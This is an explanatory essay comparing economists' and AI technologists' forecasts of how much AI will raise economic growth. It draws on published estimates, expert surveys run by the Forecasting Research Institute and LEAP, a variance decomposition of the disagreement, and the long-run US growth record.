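# Why economists forecast smaller growth effects from AI than technologists and AI researchers do

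## The two sets of forecasts and the explanations offered for the gap

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what a country produces, and in the United States it has lately run at 2 to 3 percent. Economists and technologists both expect artificial intelligence to raise that figure, but they disagree widely about how much. Most economists who have published an estimate expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Many of the people who build AI expect the economy to grow by 10 percent a year or more.

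Economists here are people trained and working in economics, whether at a university, an official body, a bank or a company. Technologists are people who build, study or lead the development of AI systems, including company heads. The groups overlap somewhat. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team of economists, and one of the highest growth figures in circulation comes from an economics paper.

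### What each side has forecast

Forecasters usually measure growth as the increase in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected predictions of AI's effect on growth between 2025 and 2035. Most economists predict that AI will add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders predict between 3 and 30.

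Daron Acemoglu of MIT is at the low end, with a forecast of 0.07 of a percentage point. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts 0.15, and researchers at the International Monetary Fund forecast 0.2 for Europe. In 2024, economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, forecast 0.25 to 0.6 for the United States. Goldman Sachs is near the top of the range, with 1.5.

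Some economists have published figures well above the usual range for their profession. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek sketched a path in 2023 that works out to 2.8 points a year, and Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy in which machines take over all work within twenty years and growth reaches about 18 percent. There are also exceptions among AI companies and researchers. TIME reported that Anthropic's economists estimated that current AI models, fully adopted over a decade, would add 1.8 points a year to the growth of output per worker, which is not far from Goldman Sachs's estimate. The figure of 30 in Cunningham's collection comes from GATE, a model built at the research group Epoch AI, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that the figure is not his personal forecast for the United States over the next ten years.

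The technologists' best-known forecasts come from interviews, essays and posts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) discuss this remark in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei gave a lower range of 5 to 10 percent, together with 10 percent unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment*.

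Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in 2024. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay from Situational Awareness on what follows once AI can do the work of human researchers, he wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year and beyond, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year." He acknowledged in the same passage that regulation and public resistance may slow growth in measured GDP. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers on social media to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s," and Elon Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas read the post as predicting a doubling every year, or 100 percent annual growth. Douglas's words would also fit two doublings over the decade, which would take only about 15 percent growth a year.

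On a podcast about AI in 2040, one of the Epoch AI staff forecast growth of 10 percent a year by 2035. The speaker expected economists to call the group insane for predicting so much growth, and AI people to say the same because it didn't predict more.

### Growth arithmetic

An economy that grows at a rate g for n years ends up (1 + g)ⁿ times its original size, so ten years at 2 percent multiply output by 1.22 and ten years at 30 percent multiply it by 13.8. The United States produces a little over $30 trillion a year. At today's prices, ten years of 2 percent growth would raise that to about $37 trillion, and ten years of 30 percent growth would raise it to more than $400 trillion.

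| Total growth per year | Output after 10 years | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the recent trend) | 1.22 times | 1.35 times |
| 3.5% (that trend plus 1.5 points) | 1.41 times | 1.68 times |
| 4.7% | 1.58 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 4.2 times |
| 16.6% | 4.6 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 51 times |
| 100% | 1,024 times | 32,768 times |

Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then calculating the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich, which sounds like a lot, takes 4.7 percent growth a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. They suspect that most people who start this way will end up with a much lower growth rate than people who name a rate directly. They also point out that growth will not jump overnight, and that after a slow start it must be faster later to reach the same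 level. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by the fifteenth requires about 6.1 percent in each of the other ten.

The top of the economists' range looks bigger when measured by the size of the economy after a decade than by annual growth. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would leave the economy about 1 percent larger, while an extra 1.5 points would leave it about 16 percent larger.

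At the other extreme is explosive growth, which Davidson (2021) defines in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* as growth in world output of more than 30 percent a year. Others define it as growth at ten times the past century's average rate for at least a decade, which is roughly the same threshold.

### Why the published numbers do not line up

Some of the figures refer to the growth that AI adds and others to total growth. Cunningham's column is for "excess" growth, meaning growth beyond what would have happened anyway, but the 18 percent from Korinek and Suh and the 30 percent from GATE are rates for the entire economy. The difference hardly matters at rates that high, but it matters at lower ones. If AI added 3 percentage points, American growth would rise to about 5 percent, whereas total growth of 3 percent is normal for a good year.

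A second mismatch lies in what is growing. Many economists forecast total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined and the usual measure of technical progress. Suppose that 60 cents of each dollar the economy produces goes to workers and 40 cents to owners of capital, which is about the American split. The textbook accounting is then:

growth of output = growth of TFP + 0.4 × growth of capital + 0.6 × growth of labor

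If TFP rises by 1 percent and the number of workers stays the same, output at first rises by 1 percent. That makes more investment worthwhile, so firms add machines and buildings until capital has grown by the same percentage as output. By then, output has risen by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 percent. A TFP forecast therefore understates the eventual effect on GDP by more than a third. Anthropic's 1.8 points of labor productivity and the 1.1 points of TFP that its economists derive from it are the same estimate in different measures. Similarly, the OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP for the United States convert to 0.4 to 0.9 points of output per worker. In 2025, OECD economists published a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points for the most exposed rich countries. Much of this apparently large upward revision came from the switch from TFP to output per worker.

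The forecasts also cover different places and periods. The IMF figure covers Europe over five years, the Penn Wharton one the United States to 2035, and GATE the whole world. Goldman Sachs expects its 1.5 points over the ten years after widespread adoption, a period that may not begin until well after 2025. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts a number of these forecasts on one chart by applying every growth rate to US GDP. It uses the middle of each range and, where a forecast was for added growth, assumes 2 percent growth without AI. This is reasonable for a chart, but it applies several forecasts to a country or decade the forecasters did not have in mind.

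The forecasts are also not independent of one another. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements took their 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, then worked out the effect on GDP. The IMF researchers and a team writing for the European Central Bank reused Acemoglu's method. Several similar low forecasts are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each team had worked independently.

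A collection of published forecasts also leaves out people who never made one, such as engineers with no opinion about GDP and economists who think the question is unanswerable. Published forecasts can therefore show that the two camps' spokespeople are far apart, but it takes a survey to find out how far apart the typical members are. Cunningham's notes from an AI conference, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), put the need for more forecasts of economic effects first on a list of gaps.

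### Two questions inside every forecast

Every forecast of growth from AI rests on two assumptions, whether stated or not. The first is how capable AI will become and how soon. The second is how AI of a given capability will affect output, given the time firms need to adopt it and the work it cannot do. Korinek, who now leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, explained why adoption matters in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026): "If the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it," it will not affect the economy.

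The model behind that report keeps the two apart. Users of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* choose how many tasks AI will be able to do and, separately, how much people will use it. Anthropic's economists describe three cases for the United States in 2030:

- In the modest case AI matters about as much as the internet did, and GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the technical paper, put this at less than half a point of extra growth.
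- In the substantial case AI can do half of all knowledge work, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it. GDP is 8.3 percent higher.
- In the extreme case AI does nearly all knowledge work, GDP is 32.4 percent higher, and growth reaches 15 percent a year.

Only the last of these reaches Amodei's range. All three are conditional forecasts, which assume that a stated scenario comes true. An unconditional forecast weights every scenario by how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Comparing a conditional number from one camp with an unconditional number from the other can easily make the gap look bigger than it is, and the 18 percent from Korinek and Suh is easy to misuse this way.

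A forecaster can be bold about AI capabilities and cautious about their effect on growth, or the reverse. Moll and Imas think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already under way, but they still consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for growth over the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10 percent. In the GATE model, by contrast, growth may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about what AI with human-level abilities would do to the economy, one side put the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent and the other put it at 10 to 20 percent. More news about AI progress would not have closed that gap, because the two sides disagreed about the economic effects of a given level of AI ability.

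### The explanations on offer

One explanation is that economists give weight to steady past growth. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a nearly constant rate for about 150 years, even as electricity, cars and computers spread. A forecaster who relies on that record implicitly answers both questions without examining either. When the AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian predicted in 2022 that American growth would pass 20 percent within ten years, the economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) that he knew of no extreme GDP figures even from the second Industrial Revolution, which transformed daily life after 1870. Davidson answers this sort of argument by pointing to a longer record, in which world growth has sped up a great deal over 10,000 years.

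One answer to the first question is doubt about what AI can do. Acemoglu separates easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or choosing whom to hire, where the right answer depends on context and AI has less to learn from. Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous scale, with AI able to do steadily harder tasks. Cunningham also holds that the dispute is about AI, not economics.

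Another explanation, also about the first question, is that economists have not kept up with AI. The computing power used for leading AI systems has doubled about every six months over the past decade, and anyone who judges AI by a chatbot they tried two years ago will underestimate it. If this explanation is right, economists who are shown these trends should raise their forecasts, whereas those with considered doubts like Acemoglu's would not.

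If production needs many different tasks and AI can do only some of them, the remaining tasks limit total output, however cheap the others become. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to economists' belief in these "weak links." Aschenbrenner accepts this argument for the economy as a whole ("I think the economists' model here is correct") but denies that it applies to AI research, a small field that AI might automate completely while people still do other work, such as cutting hair.

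Slow adoption and regulation are also an answer to the second question, because both cause delay. A hospital that wants software to read its scans has to deal with medical device rules, malpractice liability and insurers' payment codes, even if the software outperforms its radiologists. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* described how long it takes to build plants and how slowly firms fit new tools into their work.

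AI Frontiers adds the automation of research, which can raise both AI's capability, by improving AI itself, and output across the economy, through discoveries in fields such as medicine or materials. If machines can make the discoveries, the number of human scientists no longer determines how fast they are made. Skeptics expect a one-time gain in the level of output, after which growth returns to its old rate, as it did after electrification.

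The countercharge, which also concerns the second question, is that technologists have missed how an economy absorbs a new technology. Moll and Imas suspect that people in AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings, where the change has been extraordinary, to an economy that consists mostly of other things. They mention motivated reasoning as another possibility, and allow that some people may simply have fallen for the elegant mathematics of growth theory.

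## What surveys show about who disagrees and why

From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to economists and to people who work on AI, asking separately about AI's progress and its economic effects. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela of the institute led the work, which the institute published in March 2026.

Economists and AI experts disagreed much less than their best-known spokespeople. The median economist and the median AI expert both expected the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year until 2030. Their forecasts differed only for the late 2040s, and differed most when they assumed that AI had advanced very fast.

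### The respondents and the questions

The institute recruited 69 economists. Each had a doctorate in economics or a related field, worked as an economist in an OECD country, and either had at least 300 citations or belonged to one of the top 100 economics departments and institutions. Forty-three study growth and technological change, 24 study AI, and two came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The survey's "AI experts" were 27 people at companies that build or apply leading AI models and 25 AI policy researchers at American think tanks and similar organizations. The other respondents were 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

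All of them read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, but it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and manage business projects that last several days. Cars drive themselves anywhere a person could. Automated laboratories speed up work on things like solar cells, though they produce improvements and not revolutions.
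- In the rapid scenario AI matches or beats the best people at most mental work, and robots can do nearly all physical work in homes and factories. Research that used to take years takes months or days. One AI system can write a prize-worthy novel and then negotiate the film contract.

An ability counted only if AI was as reliable at it as a professional and cost no more than the professional's pay. The researchers also told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that laws, social norms or slow integration might still keep people from using it.

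Respondents then gave the odds of each scenario. They forecast the average yearly growth of total GDP, not AI's contribution to it, for 2025 to 2029 and for 2045 to 2049, first unconditionally and then assuming each scenario had come true. For the unconditional and rapid-scenario forecasts, they also gave a low figure that growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding.

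### The growth forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

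The economists were more optimistic than most other professional forecasters. The institute compared their growth forecast of 2.5 percent for the years to 2030 with nine others, from sources such as the Federal Reserve, the IMF and Goldman Sachs. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and only the White House budget office's was higher, at 2.8 percent.

The economists did expect rapid AI progress to raise growth. They forecast that the economy would be 25 percent larger by 2050 in the rapid scenario than in their unconditional forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent in 1992 to 2001, when its population was growing faster. But the growth they forecast in the rapid scenario is still slower than the 4.1 percent a year that the country averaged from 1951 to 1973, even though the scenario assumes that AI has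 outdone people at most mental work for fifteen years or more. No group's median forecast was close to explosive growth.

Whether someone is an economist or an AI expert is a poor guide to what they forecast. The AI experts' forecasts varied widely around their median. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, a quarter of them forecast growth of 10 percent or more, the range Amodei predicts, and another quarter forecast 3.1 percent or less, which is below the economists' median. The middle half of the economists' forecasts ran only from 3.0 to 4.5 percent. But for the years to 2030, 16 of 66 economists expected growth of at least 5 percent in the rapid scenario, compared with 17 of 47 AI experts.

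The 1.8-point gap between the economists' median of 3.5 percent and the AI experts' 5.3 percent is also uncertain. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited, so the institute gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. This correction was sensible, but it lowered the economists' median from 4.0 to 3.5 percent, and the institute made no such correction for the AI experts. Because the samples were small, the plausible range for the median is 3.0 to 4.0 percent for economists and 3.5 to 7.0 percent for AI experts.

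A bigger concern is that the participants may not be representative. The institute invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed the survey and 121 met its criteria. Employees of AI companies responded at an especially low rate, completing 30 surveys from roughly 2,200 invitations. People willing to spend eight hours forecasting labor force participation may think about the economy differently from their colleagues, though the direction of any difference is unknown. Nearly half of the AI experts work in policy and do not build AI. The main results combine the two groups and do not separate out the forecasts of the 27 company employees.

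Respondents entered their forecasts on a screen that also showed a chart of past growth. The institute concedes that their forecasts may have stayed too close to those past rates, which would pull every group toward 2 or 3 percent and make the groups look more alike. The researchers also asked experts whose answers looked inconsistent or extreme to reconsider, then dropped some answers that still contradicted each other. This had a smaller effect, lowering the median forecast for the rapid scenario to 2030 from 4.0 to 3.7 percent among AI experts and from 3.5 to 3.3 percent among economists.

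### The reasons respondents gave

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing, and the institute offered $500 prizes for the best explanations from experts. The researchers had a language model list the reasons respondents gave, checked and corrected the list by hand, and had a second model tag each reason wherever it appeared. They then compared how often each group mentioned each reason. These counts measure how common a reason was, but not how much it influenced anyone's forecast, since a respondent can mention the aging population in passing and base the forecast on something else.

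When economists explained why powerful AI would raise growth only a little, they most often wrote that adoption would be slow and uneven, as it was with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change, which could cancel out some of the gains. Others pointed to the years it takes to build power plants, chip factories and data centers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some doubted that any developed economy could keep up double-digit growth, because none ever has.

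Some of the arguments were about GDP itself. One economist, who forecast 1.5 percent growth to 2030, wrote that many uses of ChatGPT add nothing to GDP because they involve no sale, and that if AI makes medical diagnoses cheaper, their measured output could even fall. The economist also expected the gains to go mostly to people who are already rich, leaving too little demand for everything AI could help produce. All of these views are compatible with thinking that AI will be extraordinarily good.

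The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts to 2030 often expected AI to make scientific discoveries fast enough to outweigh aging, politics and every other drag on growth. Yet some of them also expected slow adoption. One economist, who forecast 3.5 percent growth, noted that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, and expected AI adoption to be quicker but still gradual. The forecast was high because this economist hoped AI would make research more productive. Another economist, who forecast 4 percent, also expected gradual adoption until 2030 but could imagine growth of up to about 20 percent by 2050. At least in the long run, optimists and pessimists differ more over whether AI will transform research than over whether adoption will be slow.

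Superforecasters were the only group to rely on past growth more than on anything else. The policy researchers wrote about an AI investment bubble more often than the other groups did. Surprisingly, employees of AI companies brought up diminishing returns from AI more often than economists did when explaining their TFP forecasts.

Forecasts of catastrophe also make the averages harder to interpret. Some respondents gave minus 100 percent as their low growth figure for 2050 because they saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would end the economy. They also often gave some of the highest figures for good outcomes, so a low forecast can come from someone who expects AI to be very powerful.

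### How economists disagree with one another

Cunningham, who collected forecasts from both camps, argued that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters would mostly agree on growth if they agreed on how fast AI will improve, and the dispute depends much less on how quickly firms adopt AI or how well its work can replace human work. This view has some support, since Acemoglu, who forecasts almost no effect, and Korinek, who has modeled enormous ones, use similar economic reasoning but assume very different AI capabilities.

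The Forecasting Research Institute tested the claim by measuring how much of the variation in forecasts comes from each kind of disagreement. The method begins with the three figures each respondent gave for growth, the low, the middle and the high one. The researchers fitted a bell curve to them, once for the unconditional forecast and once for the rapid scenario. They had not asked for low and high figures in the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged those two and worked out which curve would make a respondent's answers add up. If p is the probability that a respondent gives to the rapid scenario, the averages must satisfy:

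unconditional growth = p × growth if rapid + (1 − p) × growth if slow or moderate

If an economist gives the rapid scenario a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 3.5 percent in that scenario and 2.5 percent overall, they must expect about 2.4 percent if progress is slow or moderate. A similar calculation gives the spread of the curve.

The researchers then pooled all the curves. This amounts to drawing a scenario at random according to the group's average odds, then drawing an economist, with a better chance for those who thought the scenario likely, and finally drawing a growth rate from that economist's curve. Repeated many times, this produces growth rates that vary, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points for 2025 to 2029. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, has the convenient property that it splits into parts that add up. If Y is growth, S the scenario and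 F the forecaster, then:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S, F)] + E[Var(E[Y | S, F] | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first part is how unsure each economist is about growth within a scenario. The middle part is how far economists' average forecasts for the same scenario differ from one another. The last part comes from differences in growth between the scenarios, and it splits again, into each economist's doubt about which scenario will happen and the disagreement among economists about the odds. For the economists' forecasts to 2030, the shares are:

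| Source of variation in forecast growth | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the odds of the scenarios | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. The median economist's low and high figures for growth to 2030 were 1.0 and 4.0 percent, a wider range than the 2.0 to 3.0 percent that contained half of the economists' middle figures. Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for about fifty times as much of the remaining variation as disagreement about its progress. The shares are similar for the late 2040s, with 19.4 percent of the variation coming from disagreement about effects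 and 0.3 percent from disagreement about progress. On this evidence, the institute rejects Cunningham's claim.

The method could have produced a result that supported Cunningham. The researchers give the example of two imaginary forecasters who expect fairly similar growth in each scenario but disagree widely about the odds of rapid progress. The first gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. The second gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. In this example, disagreement about the odds accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about effects for only 3 percent.

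Despite the 0.3 percent share, economists disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. The middle half of them put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17 to 60 percent. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect only about one point more growth in the rapid scenario than otherwise. An economist who raised the odds of rapid progress from 10 to 20 percent would raise the growth forecast by only a tenth of a point. Someone who thought rapid progress would bring 20 percent growth would raise it by almost two points. The small share therefore partly reflects the economists' belief that even extremely capable AI would have modest effects. People at AI companies who do not share that belief might well disagree with one another in the way Cunningham describes.

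Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also makes disagreement about progress look slightly smaller, because it counts disputes over which of the two is likelier as disputes about effects. The economists' median forecasts to 2030 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 2.6 percent in the moderate one. A rough calculation from those medians and the spread of odds suggests that separating the scenarios would move only one or two points out of the 16.1.

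Two other features of the survey could have had a similar effect. The question about the odds of each scenario included the average answers of an earlier expert panel (30 percent for slow progress, 48 for moderate and 22 for rapid), which may have made respondents' answers more alike. Each scenario also combined many abilities, from programming to plumbing, so two people who assumed rapid progress may have pictured AI with different abilities. The institute thinks this did little harm. Judging by the written explanations, respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

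A simpler comparison also suggests that, for the near term, economists who thought rapid AI progress more likely did not expect it to do more for growth. Those who gave the rapid scenario above-median odds forecast 3.3 percent growth under that scenario up to 2030, while those who thought it less likely forecast 3.5 percent. For the late 2040s, the first group's forecast was higher, at 4.0 percent against 3.3 percent, though the two groups' forecasts overlapped a lot.

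The shares in the table describe disagreement among economists, who mostly have the same training and use the same models, so they don't explain why economists and technologists differ. The institute found a similar pattern when it repeated the exercise with economists and AI experts in one pool, but the pooled results don't separate disagreement within each group from disagreement between the two groups.

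### The gap between economists and AI experts

The published medians allow a rough calculation of that gap for 2045 to 2049, made by multiplying each group's growth forecast for each of the three scenarios by the average odds the group gave that scenario, then adding the results. This calculation is an illustration, not one of the institute's results.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average |
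|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists' odds | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Economists' growth forecast | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.59% |
| AI experts' odds | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | |
| AI experts' growth forecast | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.68% |

Nearly all of the 1.09-point gap between the weighted averages comes from differences in the growth the two groups expect under each scenario, since they give the scenarios nearly the same odds. If the economists kept their odds but adopted the AI experts' growth forecasts, their average would rise from 2.59 to 3.64 percent, closing all but 0.04 points of the gap. If they instead kept their growth forecasts and adopted the AI experts' odds, their average would rise only to 2.61 percent.

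More than half of the gap comes from the moderate scenario. The groups are further apart on the rapid scenario, but both think it unlikely, so it contributes less to the gap.

This calculation is flawed because it averages medians. A weighted average of medians need not equal a group's unconditional median, especially when some forecasts in the group are very high. The result is close for the economists, whose unconditional median was 2.5 percent, but too high for the AI experts, whose unconditional median was 3.0 percent rather than 3.68. The unconditional medians differ by only half a point, so the split above is better evidence of where the gap comes from than of how big it is.

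A more serious objection is that the scenarios specify what AI can do at the end of 2030 but leave the next fifteen to twenty years open. Two people can assume the same AI in 2030 and still expect very different AI in 2047. If AI experts expect progress to continue and economists expect it to level off, they disagree about capabilities, but the calculation counts this as a disagreement about economic effects.

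Forecasts for the slow scenario suggest that some respondents expected AI to catch up after 2030. Even if AI was no more than a good assistant in 2030, AI experts expected growth of 2.6 percent in the late 2040s, compared with the economists' 2.0 percent, and a quarter of the AI experts expected 4.3 percent or more. Such growth is hard to explain unless AI caught up later. One superforecaster thought that human-level AI would probably exist by 2050 whichever scenario came true in 2030. An economist wrote that all three scenarios would lead to about the same AI by then, while another expected AI to plateau at some point. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024), which the Forecasting Research Institute cites, the median respondent expected AI to outperform people at all tasks by 2047, in the middle of the forecast period.

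The forecasts to 2030 avoid most of this problem because the scenarios describe AI at the end of that period. They also show much smaller gaps, with AI experts 0.3 points above economists in the slow scenario and 0.4 points above them in the other two. By the late 2040s, the gaps had widened to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 points. Some of that widening may come from the hidden disagreement about AI progress after 2030. The rest may come from real disagreement about AI's effects, since firms will have had two more decades to use AI and any differences in its expected effects will have had time to show. The survey doesn't show how much of the widening comes from each.

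In the rapid scenario for the late 2040s, economists and AI experts both gave a median forecast of 2.5 percent for TFP growth. Economists expected generative AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours, and AI experts expected 60 percent. Their forecasts for labor force participation were also close, at 55 and 54 percent. So the AI experts' higher growth forecasts don't come from expecting faster TFP growth, wider use of AI or more workers.

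That leaves capital as a possible explanation. AI experts expected 40 percent of output to go to workers by 2050, while economists expected 45 percent. When machines do more of the work, investment in them adds more to output. By the accounting in the previous section, TFP growth of 2.5 percent eventually supports about 4.2 percent growth in output per worker if workers receive 60 percent of output, and about 6.3 percent if they receive 40 percent. AI experts also expected faster growth but a lower income for the typical household, $95,000 a year against the economists' $100,000. This reading is tentative because each figure is the median answer to a separate question, and the medians may not be consistent with one another. If it is right, the dispute is about how far machines can replace workers, which is one of the economic questions that Cunningham considered secondary.

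### A second panel, with computer scientists

The institute's survey had few technologists and no separate group of computer scientists. In February 2026 researchers put a shortened version of the same questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers monthly surveys about AI. The respondents included 54 economists, 51 computer scientists and 126 AI professionals from industry and policy. These are their median answers:

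| LEAP group | Odds of slow scenario | Odds of rapid scenario | Growth to 2030, unconditional | Growth to 2030, rapid scenario | Growth 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 25% | 20% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Computer scientists | 25% | 15% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Industry and policy professionals | 20% | 23% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The computer scientists thought rapid AI progress slightly less likely than the economists did, and slow progress equally likely. But if progress was rapid, they expected growth of 5.0 percent a year by 2030, while the economists expected 3.0 percent. Different estimates of how likely rapid progress is cannot explain that gap, and neither can different guesses about AI in the 2040s, since the forecast ends in 2030. The gap is therefore stronger evidence than the calculation for the late 2040s that the two professions disagree about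 what a given level of AI would do.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because the rapid scenario sets a minimum level of AI capability but no maximum. A computer scientist may picture AI that goes far beyond the description, while an economist pictures AI that barely meets it. The computer scientists also disagreed among themselves more than the economists did. The middle half of their forecasts ran from 3.5 to 9.3 percent, compared with 2.8 to 4.8 percent for the economists.

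LEAP's economists thought rapid progress more likely than the economists in the first survey did, with median odds of 20 percent against 10, but their growth forecasts were similar. Both groups expected 2.5 percent growth to 2030, and in the rapid scenario LEAP's economists forecast slightly less, 3.0 percent against 3.3. The institute takes the higher odds as an early sign that people now expect faster progress. But the two groups were different people, and LEAP had recruited many of its economists from top departments, so the comparison does not show that anyone changed their mind.

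Economists' forecasts can stay almost unchanged even when they take news about AI into account. If they expect rapid progress to add only half a percentage point to growth, then raising the probability they give it from 10 to 20 percent should raise their forecasts by about a twentieth of a point, which is too small to notice in a survey. Their forecasts would change much only if evidence changed their minds about how very capable AI affects an economy.

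## The growth record: a century of steady growth or a long acceleration

Economists expect modest effects even from very capable AI partly because earlier major inventions did little to change the growth rate. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers. Technologists who appeal to history often start with the beginning of farming, when growth was close to zero, and see a long acceleration that may not be over.

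### Two percent a year since 1870

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Chad Jones plots American income per person on a scale where steady growth appears as a straight line. Income drops below the line in the Great Depression, rebounds during the Second World War and otherwise stays close to it. At 2 percent a year, income doubles every 35 years and grows almost twentyfold in 150 years.

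In a later article, discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Chad Jones lists the inventions of those years, from the internal combustion engine to the internet, and finds that apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Someone in 1970 who knew this was coming might well have predicted that most workers would become obsolete. The right forecast was 2 percent growth, which someone who knew only the trend would have reached more easily.

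This is a good argument against forecasts of very fast growth, but a weak one against smaller changes. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), American output per hour rose by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6 percent a year afterwards. That 0.7-point drop is bigger than many economists' entire forecast for AI, yet it barely shows in a line drawn through 150 years of growth. Swings within a single sector can be larger. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 2003) describes three decades in which TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year, followed by a decade, 1919 to 1929, in which it grew by more than 5 percent a year. American growth has also been unusually steady. Davidson notes that the pattern is less striking in other rich regions such as Western Europe.

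There is some direct evidence that economists start from the trend. In a survey of growth experts that Davidson reviews, the average forecast for world output per person was 2.1 percent a year to 2100, and every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth would average less than 5 percent. But the organizers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent American growth, without mentioning earlier centuries or AI. At a Stanford seminar in October 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, listed "anchoring on recent history" among the reasons for economists' skepticism, according to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*.

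In the survey described in the previous section, economists most often cited slow adoption when explaining their forecasts about AI, and only the superforecasters relied most on past growth. Economists may start from the historical trend, but they have further reasons for staying near it.

### Inventions may have kept growth from falling

Chad Jones also suggests another reading of the trend, that the great inventions kept growth from slowing. If so, electricity added a great deal compared with a world without it, but growth only held steady because older sources of growth were running out.

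Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb to illustrate how a source of growth runs out. Productivity grows faster while the bulb is spreading. Once everyone has one, output per hour stays higher but the bulb no longer raises it further. An economy that depends on inventions like this needs new ones to keep growing, and they have come to take more research to produce. Davidson points out that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while incomes have grown at a constant rate.

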